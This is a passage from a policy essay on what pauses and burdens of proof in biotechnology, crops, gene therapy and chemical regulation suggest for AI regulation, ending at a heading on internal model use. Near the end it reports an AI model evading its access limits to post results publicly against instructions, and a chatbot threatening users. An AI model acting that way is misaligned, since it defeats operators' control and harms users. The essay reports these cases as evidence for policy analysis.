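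About 150 people attended that meeting, at Asilomar in California, in February 1975. One working group realised that the experiments it considered potentially hazardous were the same ones that would eventually show whether the danger was real. The participants therefore agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, so that most work could go ahead before anyone knew how dangerous it was. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for adding biological containment, using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning he proposed the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and the participants overwhelmingly agreed. Four or five people voted against the final document. One was James Watson, who had signed the call for a halt seven months earlier and now wanted to end the halt without such detailed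 restrictions.

In June 1976 the NIH turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. They also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest allowed K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had used for decades. The higher levels required weakened strains, such as one that Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had designed to depend on chemicals it could not get in the human gut. The NIH banned a few experiments outright.

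### Testing the feared hazard

Two British scientists reported at Asilomar that the bacterium K-12 was unlikely to pass its added genes to other gut bacteria. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that K-12 could easily become a dangerous germ. Research unrelated to safety gave another reason for reassurance that year. Teams led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, who had both been at Asilomar, discovered that stretches of extra DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot edit these out, so an animal gene spliced straight into K-12 would often produce no working protein.

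Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH ran the most direct test of whether bacteria could carry a tumour virus into an animal and release it there. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily. In a P4 laboratory, they put its DNA into weakened K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. In March 1979 the team reported in *Science* that the live bacteria had not infected the mice with polyoma. Some mice did become infected after injections of purified DNA, or of bacterial viruses, that contained two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, but this was far less efficient than infecting them with polyoma itself.

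Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that these exceptions deserved more attention because they showed that recombinant DNA could sometimes cause an infection. Testing one virus in one species also could not show that every possible combination was safe. But the team had chosen conditions likely to reveal a real danger, so a mostly negative result was informative.

The NIH released looser rules in December 1978, before the polyoma papers came out. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, it also suggested that the burden of proof should move to people who wanted special precautions. In 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment. The polyoma experiments therefore mostly confirmed a change already under way, though officials may have known the early results. The NIH was also hardly neutral, since it paid for the research, wrote the rules and ran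 the test.

The rules did slow some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to do the work at Porton Down, the British germ-warfare laboratory, because the American rules required P4 containment. The team ended up with the rat gene instead because of contamination.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

Berg chose the participants himself, and nearly all were molecular biologists. On the third day the organisers handed out an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. Fredrickson records no formal discussion of it. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, regretted the absence of ecologists. *A Controversy On Tape* lists wider questions people were asking at the time, including whether moving genes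 between species was ethical and whether it would lead to the genetic engineering of humans.

The choice of participants affected what people learned. Molecular biologists asked whether a gut bacterium might escape and cause disease, and the NIH's experiments answered that question fairly well. The experiments did not show the effects of planting engineered crops over thousands of square kilometres, which became the main subject of dispute twenty years later.

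The public got involved anyway. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents to study the matter. The board heard scientists from both sides for several months, then recommended that the work go ahead with a few safeguards beyond those of the NIH.

### Two ways of holding back crops

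In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops, though no law required it to. In June 1999 five member states, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

The governments had tied the end of the halt to new legislation, so it could end without anyone answering a question about risk. European scientists did study GM crops in those years, often with EU money, but approvals did not depend on what they found. The halt also discouraged field trials, one source of evidence. A survey for the Commission, published in 2003, found that applications to run them had fallen by about three quarters since 1998 and that companies had cancelled research projects. A World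 Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, but did not decide whether the crops were safe. The United States, Canada and Argentina had brought the case. The new laws did make later learning easier, because they required companies to monitor approved crops and let officials trace who had received a product.

Britain's pause during the same years was more useful. The dispute there was about crops that tolerate a powerful weedkiller, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill nearly everything else. Conservationists feared this would remove the weeds that feed insects and birds. The government and the industry agreed that nobody would grow these crops commercially until researchers had measured the effect, in a programme called the Farm Scale Evaluations.

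The researchers used between 60 and 70 fields for each of four crops: beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape. They split each field in two and randomly assigned one half to the GM variety and the other to a conventional variety with its usual weedkillers. Then they counted weeds, seeds, insects and spiders. Both halves had the same farmer, the same weather and similar soil, so a consistent difference between them probably came from the crop and its spraying. The team had calculated beforehand that about 60 fields would usually be enough to detect a 50 percent difference.

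The results for the three spring-sown crops came out in October 2003. Late in the season, the weeds in the GM halves of beet and rape fields had between a sixth and a third of the mass of those in the conventional halves, and produced fewer seeds. The soil in the GM halves afterwards contained about 20 percent fewer weed seeds. These halves also had fewer butterflies. Maize fields, by contrast, had 82 percent more weed mass in their GM halves, because farmers were treating conventional maize with atrazine, an especially effective weedkiller. The EU was about to withdraw atrazine, so the researchers analysed the data again and concluded that GM maize would still have an advantage without it, though a smaller one. Winter rape, reported in 2005, had fewer broad-leaved weeds but more grasses in its GM halves.

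The trial showed that the spraying, not the altered genes, caused the harm or benefit. A laboratory test of the plants could not have revealed this. American farmers had grown similar crops since 1996 over a far larger area, but without the split fields and random assignment that made the British comparison convincing. The trial could measure the food available to birds, but not how ten years of planting across the country would affect bird populations.

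In March 2004 the British government opposed growing GM beet and spring rape as farmers had managed them in the trial, and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Britain had answered its question in about four years but still grew no GM crops commercially, so even when a restriction produces good evidence, use is not guaranteed to follow.

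### Gene therapy

Gene therapy is a harder case for restriction, because some of its harms appeared only in the people treated. It puts a working gene into a patient's cells, usually with an altered virus. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. Doctors infused the virus into his liver, and he died four days later from a massive immune reaction. The 17 volunteers treated before him had survived.

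There had been some warning before Gelsinger's death. Investigators found that some earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions that the team should have reported sooner, that monkeys had died after receiving related viruses, and that Gelsinger's own blood tests should have excluded him that day. The FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000. The NIH asked other researchers who used the same type of virus to check their records. They found 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported to the NIH as its rules required. Much of what the authorities learned after the death was therefore evidence from earlier patients that researchers had not passed on.

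The leukaemias were much harder to foresee. Boys with one form of severe combined immunodeficiency have almost no working immune system and usually die in infancy without a bone marrow transplant. From 1999 a team in Paris, led by Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo, took marrow cells from these boys, used a virus to insert the missing gene and returned the cells. A London team ran a similar trial. Most of the children gained working immune systems, but 5 of the 20 in the two trials developed leukaemia and one of them died.

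Researchers had known that this virus inserts its gene at unpredictable places and might therefore switch on a cancer gene, but they had thought this very unlikely, and animal studies had given them little reason to think otherwise. The leukaemias appeared between two and nearly six years after treatment, so a trial that followed the children for only 18 months would have found no cases.

The French authorities stopped the Paris trial after the first case, in 2002. In January 2003, after a second case, the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used similar viruses in blood-forming cells. Its advisers soon recommended that treatment continue for children with no good alternative, which limited the harm from the pause. For a child without a well-matched donor, delay could mean a riskier transplant or death.

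During the restrictions, researchers found that the virus in the leukaemic cells had often inserted itself near a gene called LMO2 and switched it on. They then built a version without the strong genetic switch responsible. In 2014 an international team reported on nine boys treated with the new version. After one to three years, eight were alive and none had leukaemia. The ninth had died of an infection he already had before treatment. This was encouraging, but some of the earlier cancers had taken longer than that to appear. In 2024 doctors reported blood cancers in 7 of 67 boys treated for a different disease with a different type of virus, which many had expected to be safer.

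Both sides of the argument about AI could cite this history. The leukaemias were discovered because patients were treated, so a longer ban on treatment would not have revealed them. But treating more children with the original virus would not have removed the cause, which researchers worked out in the laboratory while few new patients were at risk.

### Viruses made more dangerous

Waiting for an accident is a much worse way to learn about viruses that could start a pandemic. In 2012 two teams published experiments that changed H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Such work is usually called gain-of-function research.

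Experts disagreed widely about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of this work in one high-containment laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

During the pause, the NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an analysis that ran to more than 1,000 pages. The analysts had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and infect themselves, so they mostly compared the altered viruses with natural ones instead of estimating how likely a pandemic was. The missing data could have come from accident records and from watching people work with harmless materials, without creating any dangerous viruses. But the government did not require anyone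 to collect them before the pause ended. In December 2017 it resumed funding under case-by-case review, with the dispute largely unresolved, and in May 2025 it ordered another suspension.

Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who served on the government's biosecurity board, think more evidence might not have settled the matter. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), they write that informed people often could not agree because weighing risks against benefits is a question of values. They also blame loose use of the term "gain of function", which covers many harmless experiments. Both points are fair, but how often laboratories have accidents is a question of fact, and the two estimates above are too far apart to both be right.

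### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to make one, warned against it. They argued that immune systems, which recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

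An equivalent of the polyoma test would be reckless with mirror bacteria. Polyoma was already common in mice and the NIH's bacteria were feeble, so an escape would probably have done little damage. A weakened mirror bacterium might be fairly safe, but Adamala and colleagues point out that others could remove its safeguards or copy the method. They oppose building any mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they say the danger can be studied without building one.

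Much of that research uses mirror molecules. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe an experiment in which scientists could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. They also suggest studying how well ordinary bacteria grow in a broth of mirror nutrients, which poses no danger and puts them in the same position as mirror bacteria in ordinary surroundings. Cooper was one of the 38, and Sweere works for a fund set up in response to the danger, so other people should repeat and extend such tests.

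Results on treating mirror bacterial infections are mostly discouraging. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports simulations in which most of the antibiotics tested were ineffective, and the laboratory work in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* supports that finding. Cooper and Sweere expect two existing families of antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, though perhaps not well enough in a patient whose immune system doesn't help fight the infection.

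The main scientific disagreement is whether the immune system would help. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* argues that it would, because part of the complement system is always active and attacks any cell without the host's protective markers. Ordinary germs survive with molecules that disarm this defence, and the mirror versions of those molecules would not fit. Cooper and Sweere accept that parts of the complement system might work, but doubt that the body would produce enough of these defences without the usual alarm signals. Imperiale and Casadevall add that a vaccine made with right-handed amino acids has produced antibodies in mice, so the immune system can respond to at least some mirror molecules. They still conclude that the risks far outweigh the benefits.

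Experiments could narrow this disagreement. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed low-risk ones and is offering grants for them. As of February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium, though a UNESCO committee had recommended one and several American funders had refused to support work aimed at mirror life. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism, and that experts thought one was 10 to 30 years away.

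Stopping work that nobody is doing sacrifices very little. Governments would give up more if they also restricted steps toward a mirror cell, such as building a mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome could make some long-lasting drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome.

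### What separated the pauses

The length of a pause explains little about how much people learned from it. The full halt on the two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment lasted seven months, and the European halt on crops lasted about six years. People learned most about the danger when someone had turned the fear into a testable question and those who wanted to go ahead needed the answer. Molecular biologists wanted lighter rules and British seed companies wanted to sell seed, so both had reason to cooperate with the tests. By contrast, the European governments that blocked new crops were waiting for legislation, and American virologists could wait for the funding ban to end.

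The most informative restrictions also allowed some use. The NIH let most recombinant DNA work continue in containment, and farmers in the British trial planted GM crops on more than 200 farms. A government that delayed an AI model could likewise allow its release first to a group chosen by lottery. That would be a bad way to study a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the trial itself could cause the disaster, just as building a mirror bacterium to study it could. For such a model, the government would have to fund the indirect tests early in the delay.

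## Chemicals: who must produce the missing evidence

For most of the twentieth century, an American company could start selling a new industrial chemical without testing it or telling the government. People handled, breathed and drank thousands of these substances for decades, but wide use was not enough to make their risks well understood. This is strong evidence against the fourth premise, that someone will see the evidence from use and act on it in time. For most chemicals, nobody was trying to trace the harm, and a cancer that appears 30 years after exposure is very hard to trace to one substance among hundreds.

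How much people learned depended largely on the burden of proof, meaning who had to produce the evidence and whether the product stayed on sale until they did.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress declared that companies should be responsible for developing adequate data on their chemicals, but the rest of the law made this hard to enforce. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without submitting any safety data.

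Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, explained to a congressional subcommittee why the EPA rarely obtained the data later. He was a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Before the EPA could order a test, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. Then it had to write a rule and collect public comments, which could take two to ten years. In three decades, the EPA had required tests of only about 200 chemicals.

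A company had to give the EPA 90 days' notice of a new chemical and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to run any tests. About 85 percent of the notices contained no health or safety test data. EPA staff mostly estimated a new chemical's toxicity from similar molecules, a method that worked fairly well for some kinds of harm and very poorly for others.

### What decades of use had left unknown

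The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, checked what the public could find out about the most heavily used chemicals. In *Toxic Ignorance*, Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997) randomly sampled 100 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year and that regulators had already singled out for attention. They looked for six kinds of test that industrial countries had agreed in 1990 were the minimum for a first look at health hazards. These covered immediate poisoning, repeated doses, two forms of genetic damage, fertility and harm to the fetus.

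The researchers could not find enough of these tests to meet the minimum for 71 of the 100 chemicals. Scientists had tested more than 90 percent of the sample for immediate poisoning, but less than half for any effect of long exposure, and less than a tenth for certain effects on children's development. The biggest gaps were therefore in testing for slow harms, which people are also least likely to notice in ordinary use.

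Roe and colleagues counted only published studies, so companies may have known more than the survey suggests. Dow and DuPont reviewed the results for 17 of their own chemicals and agreed with 15. Dow had unpublished studies of one of the remaining two, and DuPont pointed to a published study of the other that the survey had missed. A year after the survey, the EPA did its own count and found no toxicity data at all for 43 percent of high-volume chemicals and a full basic set for only 7 percent, Applegate and Baer report in *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap*.

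In 1984 the National Research Council estimated that 78 percent of high-volume chemicals lacked minimal data. With samples of 100, the difference between 78 and 71 percent could easily be due to chance, so it is not clear that thirteen more years of use had narrowed the gap. Missing tests are not evidence of harm, and many of these chemicals were probably safe, but nobody could say which ones.

The survey embarrassed the industry into starting a voluntary programme to test 2,800 chemicals by 2004. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects* gives the expected cost as $500 to $700 million, or roughly $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical. More than eighteen months after the deadline, the Fund judged in *High Hopes, Low Marks* that the programme was still well short of its promises.

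### Why a company might prefer not to know

The 1976 law required a company that learned of a substantial risk to tell the EPA, but it did not require the company to look for one. Suppose a chemical will earn *V* = $10 million, and basic tests cost *t* = $250,000 and have a probability *p* = 0.1 of revealing a harm that ends sales.

- If the company can sell without testing, the tests cost it $250,000 plus an average of $1 million in lost sales. It gets nothing in return.
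- If it cannot sell without testing, the tests are worth 0.9 × $10 million − $250,000 = $8.75 million.

Liability could also make a company want to test. Let *q* be the chance that victims of a harmful chemical trace their illness to it and win in court, and *L* the damages they would receive. Selling untested is then worth *V* − *pqL* on average, and testing first is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *t*. Testing is the better choice when

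*qL* > *V* + *t*/*p*.

In the example, *qL* must exceed $12.5 million. If victims have a one in five chance of winning, damages must exceed $62.5 million. For a common disease that develops over decades, *q* may be close to zero, and no realistic award would make up for that. The example leaves out conscience and reputation, which lead some companies to test anyway. But it shows a weakness of liability, which Thierer and, more cautiously, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to advance rules for AI. Liability encourages research into the harms that victims can trace, and people would have learned about many of those anyway.

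### The asbestos ruling

Asbestos was a different kind of failure because its dangers were well known. The EPA started work on a ban in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it ordered a phased ban on nearly all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives by 2000 and cost $450 to $800 million, or roughly $2 to $5 million per life.

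In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban. Under the 1976 law, the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The agency had compared a ban only with no further regulation. The judges held that before banning a product, it had to work out the costs and benefits of each milder option, such as warning labels or stricter workplace controls, and show that none would be enough.

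Some of the judges' other criticisms were fair. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives by 2000, at $43 to $76 million each. The EPA had also refused to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which were known to cause cancer, so it could not prove that workers would be safer. This is a real example of Sunstein's objection to precaution. The EPA had answered, also reasonably, that regulators should not delay action on a serious and well-known risk until somebody had measured the risk of every substitute. But the burden of proof was on the EPA, so companies could go on selling asbestos.

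The court later clarified that the ban still applied to products that nobody was making or importing when the EPA issued it. Rothschild (2024) writes that after this defeat the agency never again tried to prohibit a chemical under the law as it then stood. By Stephenson's count, it had restricted only five existing chemicals since 1976. Because the EPA could not meet the standard for asbestos after ten years' work, it had little hope of meeting it for an untested chemical.

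### "No data, no market"

In 2007, the European Union made companies responsible for producing safety data on their chemicals, under a law known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR, 2018) describes the principle as "no data, no market". The company submits a file on the substance's properties and hazards, and must show how people can use it safely from production to disposal. Larger tonnages require more data, so companies have to provide expensive long-term studies only for the substances they make or import in the largest quantities. They must also share results from animal tests with others who sell the same substance.

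REACH covers old chemicals as well as new ones. The registration deadlines for existing chemicals ran from 2010 for the largest tonnages to May 2018 for the smallest, and existing products stayed on sale in the meantime. Companies have now registered more than 20,000 substances, and much of the information is public.

To assess the quality of the files, German authorities checked the data on the most important hazards in more than 3,800 of them.

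| Amount made or imported per year | Met the requirements | Did not | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 31% | 32% | about 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 44% | 19% | about 37% |

Companies departed from the standard test for about 70 percent of the data requirements. Some borrowed results from a similar chemical, and others argued that a test was unnecessary. The law allows this, partly to spare animals, but BfR reports that the justifications were often inadequate. The Food Packaging Forum reports that later results from the same project were, on average, 45 percent compliant, 24 percent non-compliant and 31 percent too complex to judge.

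The example above helps explain the weak files, because a company that skips the test most likely to reveal harm, and still gets its file accepted, keeps nearly the whole $10 million. As with medicines, the barrier to sale produces good evidence only if someone checks that evidence. The European agency has been checking more. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* reports that from 2021 to 2025 the agency evaluated over 10,000 files and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 missing items. But it had covered only about a third of the substances sold in amounts above 100 tonnes, and many files remained deficient. Some importers avoid the system altogether. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) reports that one in three of the substances inspectors checked in imported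 mixtures had no registration.

Still, an official who finds a bad file can say exactly what is missing and order the company to fix it, whereas the American regulator of the 1990s usually had no file.

In 2020 the European Commission promised to strengthen REACH, but its own review board rejected a first draft in September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission dropped the revision in April 2026. The Council of the EU attributes the decision to high energy costs, foreign competition and companies' need for stable rules. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it.

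Britain copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU, but it partly repeated the American mistake of 1976 by letting companies carry over their old registrations without the supporting data. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* reports that, as a result, most of the files the British regulator held at the end of 2025 contained little data.

### The American reform of 2016

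Yen and Bowers (2021) explain in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* that Congress rewrote the 1976 law in 2016 partly because the EPA lacked the power to get information and act on it. The EPA can now order tests in many cases without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. It must review existing chemicals in order of priority and ignore cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. It no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome option. In March 2024, the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only kind that companies still imported, 35 years after its first attempt.

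Progress is slow because the EPA still has to evaluate each old chemical itself. The law requires it to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time, each taking three years or a little more. At that rate, the EPA would finish about six a year and take over 150 years to evaluate 1,000 chemicals.

The reform was stricter about new chemicals. Before 2016 a company could go ahead if the EPA did not object in time, but now it has to wait for the agency to decide how risky the chemical is. The GAO found in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days. Manufacturers complain that the delays keep older and more harmful chemicals in use. The lawyer Peter Huber argued more generally in 1983 that regulators screen new products strictly and tolerate old ones, even where the new ones are safer. If the EPA takes two years to approve a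 solvent half as toxic as the one it would replace, workers breathe the more toxic one for two more years.

The complaint is sound when the new chemical is safer, but someone has to test it to find out. It is a better argument for faster reviews, and for holding old chemicals to the same standard, than for letting new ones through unexamined. The argument has lately gained support in Washington. In September 2025, the EPA proposed judging each use of an existing chemical separately instead of judging the chemical as a whole. In January 2026, House Republicans circulated a draft bill to ease the review of new chemicals.

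### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic compounds with bonds between carbon and fluorine, which are among the strongest in chemistry. These bonds make PFAS useful in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, but they are also why many PFAS hardly break down in nature. In 1951, DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, which it bought from 3M, at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

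The companies did learn from use. In the 1970s, 3M found fluorine compounds in its workers' blood. In 1981 it told DuPont that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in unborn rats, and DuPont moved women out of the jobs with the most exposure. DuPont found PFOA in local tap water in 1984 but told neither the EPA nor the people drinking the water. In 2005 it agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine for failing to report what it knew.

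The public learned of this mainly through the courts. A farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill sued in 1999, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the company's files. The settlement of a later class action paid for a study of about 69,000 people in the area. In 2011 and 2012 the scientists in charge reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

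Responding after the fact worked in one sense, since a lawsuit produced better evidence than either the company or the EPA had published. But it took 60 years, and it depended on a single large source of pollution and a persistent lawyer. By then nearly every American had PFAS in their blood. After 3M stopped making a related compound, PFOS, in the early 2000s, average levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 80 percent. But groundwater recovers far more slowly, and in 2023 3M agreed to pay at least $10 billion to help water suppliers test for PFAS and filter them out.

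GenX, a replacement for PFOA, complicates the case for approving new chemicals faster. The EPA let DuPont introduce it in 2009. In 2017 residents around Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX compounds were in their drinking water, and in 2021 the EPA concluded that the compounds could harm the liver at very low doses.

Regulators who examine one compound at a time cannot keep up with a family this large, so five European governments proposed restricting nearly all PFAS together in January 2023. Two years later, Agence Europe's *European Commission will not submit proposal to ban PFASs in consumer products* (2025) reported that the Commission was still waiting for its scientific committees. CIRS Group calls the proposal's workload the highest ever. In the United States, the EPA ordered companies in 2023 to report what they knew about any PFAS they had made or imported since 2011, but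 it has postponed the reporting more than once.

### The same dispute about AI

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that AI policy could develop a similar problem, because legislators who refuse to regulate until they have strong evidence of harm may also refuse the rules that would produce that evidence. One of its examples is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that AI rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

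Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Developers decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them work for AI companies or receive funding from them. A company with no legal duty to investigate may also avoid recording dangers, because lawyers warn that it can lose a lawsuit over an engineer's worried email. DuPont's files about PFOA hurt the company in court in this way.

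They propose treating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, differently from process regulation, which governs how developers do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, such as a ban on some use of a model, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports on what happens after release and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025 and the United States one. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) had similarly argued that governments could require companies to analyse and report what they were doing even if safety tests were worthless.

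The history of chemicals only partly supports this. American companies had to file a notice for a new chemical, which was a process rule, but most of the notices contained no safety data. REACH files contain far more, but many are inadequate. A process rule seems to work when it names the tests and someone checks the results. Industrial countries had agreed on six basic tests for chemicals by 1990, whereas most of the AI proposals would let developers choose which assessments to make and require them only to document those. Casper and colleagues hope that publication, and courts that compare companies' records, will raise the standard.

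A process rule can also act as a substantive one. "No data, no market" requires a company to produce data before it can sell a chemical, which amounts to a ban if the company can't produce the data because no accepted test exists.

### The case for waiting for demonstrated harm

People who want regulation tied to demonstrated harm also have a serious argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, say that estimates of the chance of disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. People can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, and a government that acted on every such story would ban many harmless ones.

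The Center for AI Policy answers that a disaster can be predictable before it has happened. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980, although it had been quiet for more than a century. But they knew how other volcanoes behaved, and they could measure the earthquakes and the swelling of the mountain. We have no comparable record of other civilisations building superintelligence. The comparison is a good argument for looking for similar warning signs in AI, which is the purpose of process rules, but a weaker argument for being confident that a disaster will happen.

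Casper and colleagues also point to the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. This example concerns the burden of proof more than missing evidence. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier shuttle flights, and the night before the launch they advised waiting for warmer weather. Managers overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

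A developer can also object that information it honestly reports under a mild rule could lead to lawsuits or much stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happened, it would be because the information had persuaded people. That is a good answer about legislation but a less convincing one about lawsuits, where a company that investigates thoroughly can end up worse off than one that avoided investigating. A legislature could deal with this by making every developer run the same tests, so that none gains by staying ignorant.

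The two camps have moved closer together. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues found these milestones too vague to use, and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. In 2025 Bommasani and a partly different group published a more concrete plan, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, in *Science*. They want policy to produce evidence as well as follow it. Governments would encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety practices, protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, and monitor harm after release, partly through incident reports. Most of these measures are also on Casper and colleagues' list.

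The remaining dispute is whether a model may be released while the evidence is missing. One possible answer for hosted models, based on REACH, is to let use continue but set a date by which the developer must produce the evidence or withdraw the model. A company offering AI companions, for instance, might have two years to complete a controlled study of dependence. A deadline would mean little for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it after release. Any evidence a government wants about such a model therefore has to come before release, as it does for a chemical that will stay in groundwater for generations.

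## Models kept from the public but used inside companies

A developer can withhold an AI model from the public and still use it heavily itself, so the second premise, that restriction reduces use, may fail for the strongest models. The premise is more plausible for chemicals, because a company barred from selling a chemical has little reason to make it in large quantities.

### How much use stays inside

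The investment fund Situational Awareness estimates in a leaked letter that Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of 2026. It also estimates that more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces these numbers, which are an investor's guesses, not Anthropic's own figures.

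The models companies use internally are also stronger than the ones they release. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project. The public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, three and a half months later. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton measures the gap using a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From late February to late September, Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about 5 points on an index of capability. The average rises to 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was suspended, because restricting the public model widened the gap.

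Internal use can reveal risks that tests have missed. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that the company's earlier tests had not caught. In one case the model got round the limits on its outside access and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on the company's own chat system. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access.

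This is good evidence for the first premise, since the failures appeared only in use. It is also evidence that internal use can be informative. But only OpenAI could see the failures, and outsiders learned of them when it chose to publish.

### What employees told Axios

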